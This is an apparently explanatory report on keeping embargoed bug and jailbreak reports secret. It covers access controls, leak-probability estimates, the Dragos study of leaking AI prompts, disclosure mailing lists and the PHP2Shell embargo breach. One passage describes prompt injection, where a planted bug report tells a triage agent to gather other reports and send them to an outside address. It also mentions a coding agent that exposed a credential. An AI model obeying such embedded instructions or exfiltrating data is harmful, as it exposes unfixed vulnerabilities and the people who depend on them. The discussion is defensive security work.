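Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of embargoed jailbreak reports from any AI developer, or of unpublished bug reports from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. In the closest cases, intruders stole other information, such as design details from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't always discover such thefts or announce them.

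Many database owners learn that someone has read their secret reports only because that person makes contact. Birsan reported himself to Google, and the researcher who had the analyst's cookie reported himself to HackerOne. HackerOne's dishonest employee wrote to the victims to ask for money. A spy would not make contact. Mozilla's intruder had access to Bugzilla for at least 11 months, and F5 described its intruders' access as long-term.

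Owners who discover a theft may keep it secret. Microsoft never announced the theft from its database, and the public learned of it more than four years later because former employees talked to a reporter. The break-in at OpenAI's forum also became public through the press, more than a year after it happened. F5 did announce its break-in, but only after a delay that the government had approved. A theft from an AI developer in the summer of 2026 could still be secret for any of these reasons.

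The law often doesn't require a break-in to be announced. DIVD reported its break-in to the Dutch data protection authority, but European privacy law requires such notices only when personal data is involved, and a bug report may contain nothing personal except the researcher's name. The US rule that applied to F5 covers only publicly traded companies, and only incidents that would matter to their investors. A company could conclude that the theft of a hundred jailbreak reports would not affect its share price.

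Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10 percent chance that somebody stole reports from a particular developer last year. If the public hears about nine in ten such thefts, a year without news should lower that estimate to about 1 percent. If the public hears about only three in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 7 percent. Nobody has measured the share of thefts that become public, but the known cases suggest that it is well below nine in ten.

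A stolen jailbreak would be harder to trace than a stolen software bug. Mozilla could connect the Firefox attack to a bug database entry the intruder had opened. If an AI developer saw someone use a jailbreak from its files, it would also have to consider whether that person had found it independently, since many testers try similar ideas. Several companies may have reports of the same jailbreak, so even proof of theft might not show which company it was stolen from.

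## Access controls for sensitive reports

A developer can't rule out a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but it can limit how many reports one account can open and how much of each report is visible to that account. Most of the controls for this are old and well understood, and all of them take somebody's time. AI developers have published little about which ones they use, apart from OpenAI's restricted mailing list for outgoing disclosures.

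### Why the number of readers matters

CERT/CC's formula for the chance that an embargoed report leaks, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to people inside one company. *n* is the number of readers, and *p* is each reader's independent chance of leaking the report within a year through carelessness, a stolen password or dishonesty. If *p* is 0.1 percent, a report with 200 readers has about an 18 percent chance of leaking in a year, compared with about 1.2 percent for a report with 12 readers.

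The risk also depends on how long people have access. If the 200 people can read the report for only six weeks, the chance of a leak falls to about 2.3 percent. When the probabilities are small, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of readers times the number of days, so halving either one roughly halves the risk.

In practice, the risks from each reader are not independent, because readers share a login system, a chat service and software for managing laptops. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a break-in to these shared systems exposes the report, no matter who is on the list. The total annual risk is then about 20 percent with 200 readers, 3.2 percent with 12, and 2.1 percent with one. Below about a dozen readers, most of the risk comes from the shared systems, so moving the report to a separate system would reduce the risk more than removing another reader.

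Extra readers can also add less risk than they would if their chances of leaking were independent. If a fake login page fools either everybody or nobody, 200 readers are no more likely to leak the report than one. Some readers are also riskier than others. A contractor with a 1 percent chance of leaking, perhaps because he works on his own unmanaged laptop, adds about as much risk as ten ordinary employees with a 0.1 percent chance each.

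Across a tracker, restricting who can read each report limits how much one stolen account exposes. At a hypothetical company with 200 employees and 1,000 reports, one account exposes all 1,000 if everyone can open everything. If each report has 12 readers and the company spreads the work evenly, one account exposes 60. The chance that at least one of the 200 accounts leaks something during the year is 18 percent either way.

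### Choosing who can open a report

The most direct control is a separate list of readers for each report. CERT/CC does something similar in VINCE, its website for coordinating disclosures, where only the people and organisations it has added to a case can see it. Each vendor manages its own users there, so adding one vendor may let in a whole team. On GitHub, a project's administrators can open a private report and invite other people. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to invite the person who reported the bug, who already has a working reproduction and can check the fix. These lists stop curious or compromised colleagues from browsing reports, but somebody has to keep them up to date, and they may leave out the person who knows the faulty code best.

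Rules based on roles and attributes save some of the work of naming people individually. A company might admit anyone on the security team, or any engineer who maintains the affected component and is using a company laptop. Bugzilla controls access mainly through groups. To open a bug, a user normally has to belong to every group attached to it, although the reporter and the people copied on the bug can usually see it too. Mozilla has separate security groups for different parts of Firefox, so a specialist in video code doesn't automatically see flaws in the encryption code.

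Google's Chromium project, which produces the code behind the Chrome browser, widens access to a bug report in stages. At first, its security staff and the engineers working on the bug can read the report. After the fix, the project gives access to companies that build their own browsers from the same code, and it normally makes the report public some weeks later. A mistake in such access rules can expose a report to hundreds of people without anyone noticing. People who change jobs also keep access through their old group memberships.

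Setting access to expire helps remove people who no longer need to see a report. An engineer might get 14 days to work on a fix and have to request more time. Expiry doesn't remove copies she has already downloaded, and it could lock her out in the middle of an urgent repair. Tools don't always support time limits, either. The PHP Foundation notes that a GitHub advisory has no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so maintainers and researchers have to agree on the timing in conversation and remember it themselves.

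A company can also require a second person to approve each request. This would have made the 2022 thefts at HackerOne harder, because the employee would have needed a colleague's approval for every report he wanted to copy. But a team that triages 50 reports a day would have to interrupt somebody 50 times, and the approvers would soon approve requests without reading them. This control makes more sense for rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting hundreds of reports at once or opening a jailbroken model's answer to a question about weapons.

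### Storing the dangerous parts separately

Most people who open a report don't need the proof of concept. A manager deciding which bug to fix first needs the severity and the affected product. If the company keeps the proof of concept in a separate store, someone who breaks into the tracker gets the description but still has to build an attack from it. This helps less when the description names the exact function and lists the steps to trigger the bug, so the company may need to move those details to the separate store too.

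Keeping these files out of the tracker also protects the tracker itself. The PHP Foundation warns maintainers to treat a crafted image or document as code, and to isolate any program that opens it. A tracker that automatically previews attachments would routinely open such files. Hacktron got into OpenAI's help forum through a flaw in image-handling software, and a bug tracker that uses similar software could be vulnerable in the same way. Separate storage is less convenient, since an engineer has to request the file and move it to an isolated machine before she can reproduce the problem.

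Encryption protects a report only if the thief can't also get the key. Ordinary disk encryption is little help against an intruder who logs in to the tracker, because the tracker decrypts reports for any user with permission. A stronger arrangement encrypts each report with its own key and stores the keys in a separate system run by different administrators. Anyone who copies the database or a backup, including a dishonest database administrator, then gets only unreadable text. An intruder who controls an authorised reader's laptop can still read whatever that reader can. The company also can't run ordinary text searches on the encrypted reports, which makes duplicates harder to spot, and it can't recover a report if it loses the key.

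Encrypting each report with its own key makes it much easier to delete. A company that removes an old report from its tracker may still have it in dozens of backups, but destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Engineers may need some details in case the bug returns, but they can often keep a test that detects it and delete the working attack. The company may also want to keep the record of who opened the report, in case the contents turn up elsewhere later.

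### Detecting a leak

Access logs record who opened which report, when and from which device. They don't stop anyone from reading a report, but they let a company work out what a compromised account exposed. HackerOne used them to identify its dishonest employee within a day of the complaint. To catch someone earlier, the company has to look for unusual behaviour, such as an analyst who normally opens 15 reports a day opening 90, or an engineer reading about products he doesn't work on, though false alarms take up staff time. The logs can also be sensitive, since they may contain report titles and search terms.

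A decoy is a report of an invented bug that nobody has a reason to open. It can also contain a fake web address or password that alerts the company when someone tries to use it, even if the thief read the report in a copy stored elsewhere. With 10 decoys among 1,000 entries, an intruder who opened 100 entries at random would hit at least one about 65 percent of the time. An intruder looking for serious bugs would be more likely to hit one if the decoys described serious bugs. A few people need to know which reports are decoys, or engineers will waste days trying to fix them.

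Marked copies help the company trace a leak. It gives each reader a slightly different version of the report, for example by choosing between two equivalent phrases in several places. Eight such choices produce 256 versions. If somebody publishes the report word for word, the company can tell whose copy it was, but not whether that reader leaked it or someone stole it. Two readers who compare their copies can find the differences, and anyone who rewrites the report, or asks an AI model to summarise it, may remove the marks. Marks are harder to put in proof-of-concept code, because a careless change might stop it from working.

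### Copies outside the tracker

Even if a bug tracker has excellent access controls, its notification emails can send a report's contents to many inboxes whenever someone adds a comment. To prevent this, Mozilla's Bugzilla encrypts notification emails for restricted bugs. If a recipient hasn't supplied an encryption key, the email leaves out the sensitive contents and the recipient has to log in to read them. This is irritating for the recipient, but it keeps the text out of mailboxes, phones and the mail provider's backups.

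Engineers also discuss bugs in chat, where it is easy to add a colleague, who can then read all the earlier messages. Other programs may also read the channel. Slack's *Router* listing describes a service from the finance company Ramp that passes requests to AI models chosen by the customer. By default, Ramp records the models' inputs and outputs and keeps them for a year. Users can turn off recording, but this doesn't delete what Ramp has already stored. An engineer who used the service to summarise a discussion of an unfixed bug could leave copies with both Ramp and the company that runs the model.

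Code is harder to hide than a report because engineers have to share it to get it reviewed. A branch called "fix-font-overflow" reveals the flaw to every employee with access to the repository, even if they can't open the report. The PHP Foundation recommends neutral commit messages and suggests turning a reproduction into a minimal test that demonstrates the flaw without being a working exploit. It also accepts putting the advisory's reference number in the final commit, because outsiders can't look the number up until the advisory is public. Mozilla tells its engineers to keep tests and comments that reveal the flaw out of public code until users have had time to update.

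An internal search engine can expose parts of a restricted report to people who aren't allowed to open it. If the search engine indexes the bug tracker but checks permissions only when someone clicks on a result, the results page may show the report's title and a line of its text. Even if the title is removed, someone who searches for a function's name can see that a restricted report mentions it. The safest approach is to leave restricted reports out of the general index and provide a separate search for the few people who triage them.

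Backups need their own list of permitted readers, because the administrators who restore them can often read everything in them, even though nobody considered those administrators when deciding who should see a particular bug. This is one of the better reasons to use separate encryption keys, which let administrators restore a report without being able to read it.

### AI assistants and agents as readers

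An AI assistant that can search an employee's email, chat and code can read any report that has passed through them. If it uses the employee's permissions, it doesn't give other colleagues access, but it may create copies in conversation logs and on another company's servers. If it has its own account with access to the whole tracker, anyone who can question it is a potential reader. In that case, 200 people might be able to get a summary of a report that only 12 are authorized to read.

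Attackers can also manipulate an assistant through the text it reads. AI models have trouble distinguishing the instructions they should follow from other text, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page or document. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Rich Harang of Nvidia told designers at a 2025 security conference to assume this would happen. His rule was "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". Bug reports are especially exposed because strangers write them. An attacker could submit a false report with hidden instructions telling the triage agent to collect other reports and send them to an outside address.

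The developer can limit the damage from a malicious report by giving the agent one report at a time, with no internet access and no memory of earlier reports. But the agent then can't check for duplicates. A separate program could do that by comparing short descriptions and returning only the number of the matching report, which a person would then open. This is slower than letting one agent read everything, but it prevents a malicious report from reaching the others through the agent.

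An agent can also expose stored data by leaking a credential. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that a coding agent at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, exposed a credential for a GitHub repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July 2026. The prompts were requests to three models that anyone can download and run.

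### How Dragos traced leaking prompts

People who send prompts to a hosted model normally can't see who else reads them. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested this between July and November 2026, using the same principle as a decoy report, and published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). His team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials. The credentials included keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

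Researchers sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Anyone who later used a secret must therefore have learned it from that request. The researchers also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers to find out which routes leaked.

Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that attackers broke into three companies that host AI models, starting in mid-July, and that none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, the attackers stole every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and these requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, and the stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of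 requests to AWS.

The host had rejected some of the stolen prompts before they reached a model, which suggests the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that one attacker appeared to have broken into two of the hosts and was using secrets from both on a single rented server. This attacker also used ARTEX, the tool DIVD identified after its own break-in, to check that stolen keys still worked.

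Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered access to models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and read what customers sent. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' servers. He received a planted key through a routing service that was quietly passing some of its traffic to the marketplace.

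A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened the links in about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent storage. Some prompts sent to American hosts also triggered visits from the laboratory's system.

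An automatic visit to a link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) recounts that on November 24 the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had copied links from some requests and visited some of them. MiniMax said it had turned this off for the affected routes, deleted the links from its security logs, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked. A company using decoy reports would get false alarms from this kind of scanner.

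Another of the leaks is less likely to have come from a scanner. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Three desktop computers and three phones opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the full version must have had a stored copy.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, responded by removing three of them. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the entry points through which hosts offer particular models), some only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It did not name the hosts it removed. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but those are also the three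 hosts whose public statements OpenRouter links to, so ENTER.CO may have confused the two lists.

### Pasting a report into a hosted model

The attackers described in the study were looking for passwords and keys, and the study does not show that anyone stole a bug report. Three breached hosts are too few to estimate how likely a particular service is to leak a particular prompt. But attackers who copied every request sent to a host during a given period would also have copied any bug report sent then. Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with its own.

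The damage from a stolen vulnerability report would also be harder to repair. Together AI and the other hosts advised customers to replace any passwords or keys in the affected prompts, which takes a few minutes, but a thief can use an unfixed vulnerability until users have installed a patch. The report's owner probably wouldn't learn of the theft, because the report, unlike the Dragos prompts, contained no planted key to set off an alert.

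Some of the usual precautions would do little to protect a report sent to a hosted model. Moore recommends filters that remove passwords and keys from prompts. These work because most keys have a recognisable format, but a description of a faulty function looks like any other technical writing. A zero-retention setting controls what an honest host stores, but it can't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. If a tester pastes in a jailbreak and the host's filter blocks it, the host has still received the text.

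In Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore says that a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive a request. Each company further along the route can see the whole prompt. He recommends that people who can't run a model themselves send prompts directly to a large provider, which cuts out the resellers.

The large providers still keep some prompts. According to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*, Anthropic keeps them for 30 days for certain models to detect misuse, and OpenAI offers eligible business customers a service that stores neither prompts nor answers. If a maintainer pasted a report into a model with 30-day storage and released a patch two weeks later, the provider would still have the report for about two more weeks.

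The cautious choice for a serious unfixed bug is to run the model on a machine the organisation controls. Northrop Grumman, the aerospace company, runs open models on servers with no outside connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Dragos's cheapest example of a complete machine costs $6,950, which is a lot for a volunteer, and it would run a weaker model than the best hosted ones. A maintainer without such a machine could ask a hosted model general questions about the type of bug, without naming the project or function or sharing the proof of concept.

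AI developers can run their best models on their own servers, so they can avoid outside hosts. They still have to decide who can read the conversation logs. An engineer who pastes a restricted report into the company's ordinary internal assistant may copy it from a store that 12 people can read to one that several hundred can.

### A design for a universal jailbreak report

The controls are easier to judge together. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak for Brindle, the invented model, and proves it by getting detailed answers to dangerous biology questions. The developer splits her report into three records, each with its own encryption key and readers. The last column uses the 0.1 percent yearly chance per reader and leaves out shared systems.

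| Record | Contents | Readers inside the company | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Model version, kinds of request affected, success rate, severity, progress of the fix | 40: everyone below, plus managers, product staff, lawyers and press officers | 3.9% |
| Method | The jailbreak text and its variations | 10: two triagers, five classifier engineers, two testers and the head of safeguards | 1.0% |
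| Harmful output | The dangerous questions and Brindle's answers | 3: two biology specialists and a senior colleague who settles disagreements | 0.3% |

The company stores the jailbreak method and the dangerous answers separately. None of the 10 people who can see the method can open the answers, and the three specialists who can open the answers don't see the method, so a thief would need at least two accounts to get both. If the company kept everything in one document, all 40 people could read the answers.

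The split has to begin when the report arrives. The tester files the summary and method through a restricted form and encrypts the answers so that only the specialists can open them. If the form belongs to a bug bounty platform, the platform's staff may also be able to read the method, and the table doesn't include them. Brindle's ordinary conversation logs also contain the tester's whole session. The developer has to move those entries into the restricted store on the first day, or anyone who can search the logs can read the jailbreak and the answers together.

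A triager then runs the jailbreak on an isolated copy of Brindle. The model's answers go straight to the specialists' store, and the triager sees only that the model didn't refuse. A specialist asks to open the answers, a second person approves, and the specialist grades them for accuracy and detail. The grade goes into the summary, so the 40 readers learn how serious the problem is without seeing the answers.

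Engineers need examples of dangerous answers to train a classifier that recognises them. The developer can run the training on a machine that reads the examples but gives the engineers only the finished classifier and its error rates. A colleague has to review the engineers' code before it runs, because an engineer could write a program that prints the examples. When the classifier misses a dangerous answer, the engineers can't look at it and must ask a specialist to describe it. This could add days to the repair, so the restriction is probably justified only for material that would still be dangerous after the fix.

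Access to the method expires after 14 days unless the head of safeguards renews it. The company bars its general AI assistant from both restricted records. The engineers use an isolated copy of Brindle, and its conversations are kept in the same store as the method. Once the fix passes, the jailbreak text stays in an automatic test that runs it on each new version of the model and reports only whether it worked. The company destroys the key to the harmful answers after it has settled the severity and paid the tester.

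This design would not stop someone who took over the machines that run the training, or an engineer who memorised the method and told a friend. The jailbreak may also be simple enough for an outsider to discover without a leak.

### Whether tight access slows repairs

Some engineers would object that this secrecy keeps out the people who could fix the problem. The objection is serious because fast repair has limited the damage in several past break-ins. A small group may not include the engineer who wrote the faulty code, or the one who would recognise the same mistake in another component, and it can search less code than a large group. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to search for similar bugs before they publish an advisory, since the advisory draws attention to that kind of weakness.

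The effect on risk depends on the length of the delay. Suppose 40 people can read a report and fix the bug in 10 days. With the same 0.1 percent yearly chance of a leak per reader, the chance of a leak before the fix is about 0.11 percent. If only 10 people can read it and the fix takes 30 days, the chance falls to about 0.08 percent. But an outsider might also find the bug independently. If the chance of that is 5 percent a year, the chance that it happens before the fix rises from about 0.14 percent over 10 days to 0.42 percent over 30. The total risk roughly doubles, even though a leak is less likely.

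If the smaller group needed only 12 days, the total would fall from about 0.25 percent to 0.20 percent. So a developer should measure how long engineers wait for access, as well as how many people have it. When the developer can fix a bug on its own within hours, the number of readers matters far less than getting the right engineer immediately. The case for a short list is stronger when the repair will take months anyway, as it may with a jailbreak or a bug in a volunteer's project, because extra readers would have all that time to leak the report.

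Much of the delay comes from waiting for permission, and a company can remove that wait without opening the report to everyone. In Bugzilla, someone working on a restricted bug can usually give a colleague access by copying her on it. A developer could let staff share the method in the Brindle case the same way, with an alert to the head of safeguards and a review the next day. Engineers outside the group can also help without reading the report. Someone who knows only that the font code lacked a length check can look for missing length checks elsewhere.

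## Sharing a report before the public release

Some people outside the company need a report before the public does, and limits on internal access don't cover them. When an AI model finds a bug in a library that most Linux servers use, the library's maintainers can write the fix, but most users will get it from other suppliers. Those suppliers need time to prepare, so they receive the patch, and sometimes the whole report, under embargo.

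### Why distributors and defenders hear early

Most people get open-source software from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or from a hosting company that runs the server for them, rather than directly from the project that writes it. Distributors test thousands of programs together and send out updates. If a distributor first saw a fix on release day, it might need days to build and test its own packages, and attackers would spend that time studying the public fix.

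Security companies use early notice to write rules that recognise an attack and block it before it reaches the server, which protects people who are slow to update. The companies need to know what the attack looks like to write these rules, so they often receive a more dangerous part of the report than distributors do.

Suppose that Foldermill, the invented document library, runs on 100,000 servers, and that 70,000 of them get it from distributors who need two days to prepare an update. Telling the distributors a week early prevents up to 140,000 server-days of exposure. But if somebody leaks the flaw at the start of that week and the maintainer doesn't notice, attackers get seven days against all 100,000 servers, or 700,000 server-days. If every server-day is equally dangerous, the week's notice is worthwhile only when the chance of such a leak is below 20 percent. Two days' notice still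 gives these distributors enough time, but it limits the worst leak to 200,000 server-days, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of that leak is below 70 percent.

### The lists and what enforces their rules

Openwall runs a private mailing list called linux-distros for the security teams of Linux distributions. It allows embargoes of up to 14 days but asks for less than seven where possible. When the embargo ends, the person who brought the flaw to the list must post it publicly. To join, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation, at least a year's record of prompt security fixes, and someone known to the community who will vouch for it.

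Senders encrypt each message to the list's key. The list's server decrypts it and encrypts a separate copy for each subscriber. This keeps anyone who intercepts the mail from reading it, but not someone who controls the server. This happened to vendor-sec, an older list with the same purpose. In March 2011 Marcus Meissner, who ran it, announced that an intruder had probably been reading its mail since at least January. The intruder then returned and wrecked the machine, and the list closed.

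Members of the linux-distros mailing list accept its policy when they join, but they don't sign a contract with penalties. A distribution that leaks a report can lose its place on the list, and it would then learn about later bugs after its competitors do.

The Xen Project makes software that lets one physical machine run many virtual ones, and many cloud companies have built their services on it. The project publishes its rules for who can receive advance notice. Public hosting providers, large organisations that use Xen, vendors of Xen-based products and distributors can apply. The project usually plans to tell members two working weeks before everyone else. During that time, members may tell their customers that a problem exists and give its reference number and the planned date of the public release, but they may not say what the problem is. Here too the main penalty is removal, which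 would be visible because the membership list is public.

Xen's members can install a fix on their own servers early only if the notice for that flaw permits it, because customers can tell when a cloud company restarts thousands of machines. In September 2014 Amazon restarted fewer than a tenth of its cloud servers to install a fix early, and told customers that Xen would publish the problem on October 1. Anybody could work out that Xen had a serious flaw, but not where it was.

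Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP), started in 2008, gives security companies technical details of bugs in its products before the monthly patches come out, so that they can prepare to detect attacks. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Microsoft can expel any that break it. Microsoft could in principle also sue, but a lawsuit against a foreign company that denied being the source of a leak would be slow, and winning it would not make the bug secret again.

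Many organisations also label what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colours that show how far the recipient may share the information. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains the definitions. Only the individual recipients may see red information. Recipients may share amber information inside their organisation and with clients who need it, but they must keep "amber+strict" information inside the organisation. They may share green information with a wider professional community but not with the public, and clear information with anyone. If Foldermill's maintainer sent a hosting company an amber warning, the company could tell the customers at risk. If the warning were amber+strict, the company could prepare its own servers but could not tell its customers.

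Akamai, which sells protection for websites, dates the protocol to 1999 and says it isn't legally binding. It relies on participants choosing to follow it, so a careless recipient risks only the loss of other people's trust. The colour also doesn't show when the secrecy ends, so the sender has to state that separately.

### From the first PHP reports to the release

About 70 percent of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, according to figures in Infosecurity Magazine. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run code on a web server.

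The PHP Foundation published its own account that day. The August and September dates in the table come from a summary of that account, @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. Most of the October times come from another summary, Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and the two Amazon entries come from Infosecurity Magazine.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | A researcher at Calif, a California security company, and OpenAI independently report the same underlying flaw |
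| August 24 | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports another way to attack PHP |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports further ways |
| October 17 | Somebody tries an exploit on an Amazon decoy server |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers spread on forums and social media |
| October 20, 19:30 | The PHP team announces the coming release and moves it from October 22 to October 21 |
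| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys begin to record more attempts |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

Press reports disagree about the originally planned release date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* gives October 21 and treats October 22, the date in the leaked post, as the poster's mistake. According to the Foundation, the release was planned for October 22 until the leak. The team moved it forward by only one day so that distributors would still have time to prepare.

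The repair took 71 days from the first reports. PHP's developers had known of early signs of one flaw since 2024, but made it their top priority on August 11. They had to avoid breaking existing websites and third-party PHP extensions. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the Foundation had also begun using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, and that OpenAI says it coordinated the international response.

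The PHP team says in its *News Archive* (2026) that Linux distributions and companies that support old PHP versions received the patches in advance, but it doesn't name the channel. The whole repair took about five times as long as the maximum embargo on the linux-distros list, so a project using that list would have had to finish most of the work before telling the distributors anything.

Advance notice also didn't cover every supplier. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) advised people who relied on one volunteer-run repository to get PHP elsewhere, because it would have no updates on release day. Cloudflare, however, had rules against the known attacks in place for all its customers, including those on free plans.

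### The attempt on October 17

Amazon runs decoy servers, known as honeypots, to record what attackers do. One of them recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the release and three days before the identifiers spread, so the attacker could not have learned of the flaw from the public leak.

Where the attacker got the exploit "remains unclear", according to Amazon's statement in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Someone may have leaked or stolen an embargoed report, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, and Wiz reported a related attack 13 days later. With three groups reporting so close together, the attacker could also have found the flaw by October without a leak.

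Amazon thinks an attacker was responsible, because the attempt came through a commercial anonymity network while the flaw was still under embargo. This is reasonable, although a careless researcher testing an exploit might use such a network too.

Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* cites Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, as saying that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Amazon announced its finding only after the release, so Barron may have been describing only what people had told the Foundation by then. Her statement and Amazon's finding could also both be right if she meant successful attacks, since a decoy can record an attempt that would have failed on a real website.

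### What the public learned, and when

The PHP embargo failed in stages. The public first learned that the flaws existed and roughly how severe they were, then saw that an exploit worked, and then could obtain the fix. Each stage helped attackers and defenders to a different degree.

The trouble started with a post on Hacker News, an online forum. The writer gave the two CVE identifiers, claimed that the flaws affected every version back to PHP 5, and said that an attacker could take over a server. Attackers could learn from the post which program to search and what kind of flaw to look for, but not enough to build an exploit. Within hours, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, a researcher had put up a website with what he claimed were full details and two proofs of concept. iTnews could not confirm that they worked.

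PHP's public pre-release builds had also revealed a small clue. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, used them to correctly predict the version numbers of the four fixed releases. The numbers alone probably didn't help an attacker, but his prediction shows that an embargo has to cover build systems and release pages as well as the report.

The poster gave both flaws the maximum severity rating of 10, whereas PHP rated them 9.2. An attacker would have seen either rating as reason enough to start work. The ratings also frightened administrators who had no patch to install yet. Public bodies in France, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate also took down the government website that carried its own advice on the flaws.

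A project can reasonably announce that a flaw exists and how severe it is if the fix is nearly ready. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) describes a PHP notice that gave the number of flaws, their rating and the time of the release, but no affected versions or description. Administrators could use it to list their servers and arrange for someone to be at work. PHP did the same in November. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* reports that the team announced the date of its next critical fixes and withheld the technical details until the release.

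Once Chainguard's patched software was public, attackers could compare it with an unpatched copy. Its compiled code was harder to read than source code, but attackers have long had tools for this. For the next six hours and 19 minutes, anyone could study the fix while most PHP users still could not install it from their normal supplier.

Calif's video showed its proof-of-concept exploit succeeding against several targets. Calif took the video down, but copies had already spread, and Mynavi News reports that they helped other people investigate the attack. A video proves that an attack is possible, and details on the screen may show which approach worked. It is still far less useful than the code, because a viewer has to write the exploit.

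The damage from the early exposure is hard to measure. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company saw thousands of exploit attempts in the 10 hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and eventually millions. These figures include failed attempts, and many of the exploits in circulation were useless. Attackers also had to get past a standard protection that places a program's code at unpredictable locations in memory.

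The first confirmed successful attack came after the release. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that attackers ran a command on a decoy server belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi, and that a second expert confirmed it. About three weeks after the release, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. By November 19, Cybernews had reported dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network connected to the US government. More than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched at that point, so most of the later victims would probably have been vulnerable even if nobody had broken the embargo.

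### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard supplies companies with software and keeps it patched. Like other distributors, it had received the PHP patches so that it could have updates ready at the agreed time. The Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo unilaterally and disregarding weeks of work by many organisations.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised on LinkedIn but also defended the decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he wrote that he had made it after speaking to several other researchers, that he had told the group immediately after publishing, and that he had released the fix to everybody and not only to his customers. (A later Tom's Hardware article calls the release an accident, which doesn't fit his explanation.)

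Lorenc gave a fuller defence to POLITICO, which Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* summarises. He said attackers were already exploiting the flaws and that he had enough evidence to justify releasing early. Others disputed this. He denied causing problems for other defenders but conceded that how much evidence should be enough was a "grey zone".

Amazon's records support part of his argument, because they are good evidence that people were already trying to attack PHP when Chainguard published. Amazon's decoys had been receiving attempts for more than five hours by then, and the variety of the attempts suggested several attackers. There was little evidence that the attacks were succeeding. Amazon couldn't tell whether any of them would have worked on a real server, and Root.cz describes the exploits circulating before the release as non-functional.

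Even with better evidence, Chainguard could have shown it to the PHP team before releasing the fix, and the team could have considered releasing to everyone at once. In its notice the evening before, the team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or attackers began exploiting the flaws. Lorenc was relying on much the same condition, but PHP had kept that decision for itself. He told the group only afterwards, so the other distributors found out when attackers could already study the fix. PHP might have refused, and Chainguard's users might have waited six more hours, but a distributor accepts that risk when it takes the patch under embargo.

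Barron told POLITICO that the Foundation was disappointed and hoped the two organisations could rebuild trust. Removing Chainguard from future notices would be a stronger response, but it would delay fixes for Chainguard's customers. Any list that relies on expulsion has this problem, and it is worst with the largest distributors because so many people depend on them.

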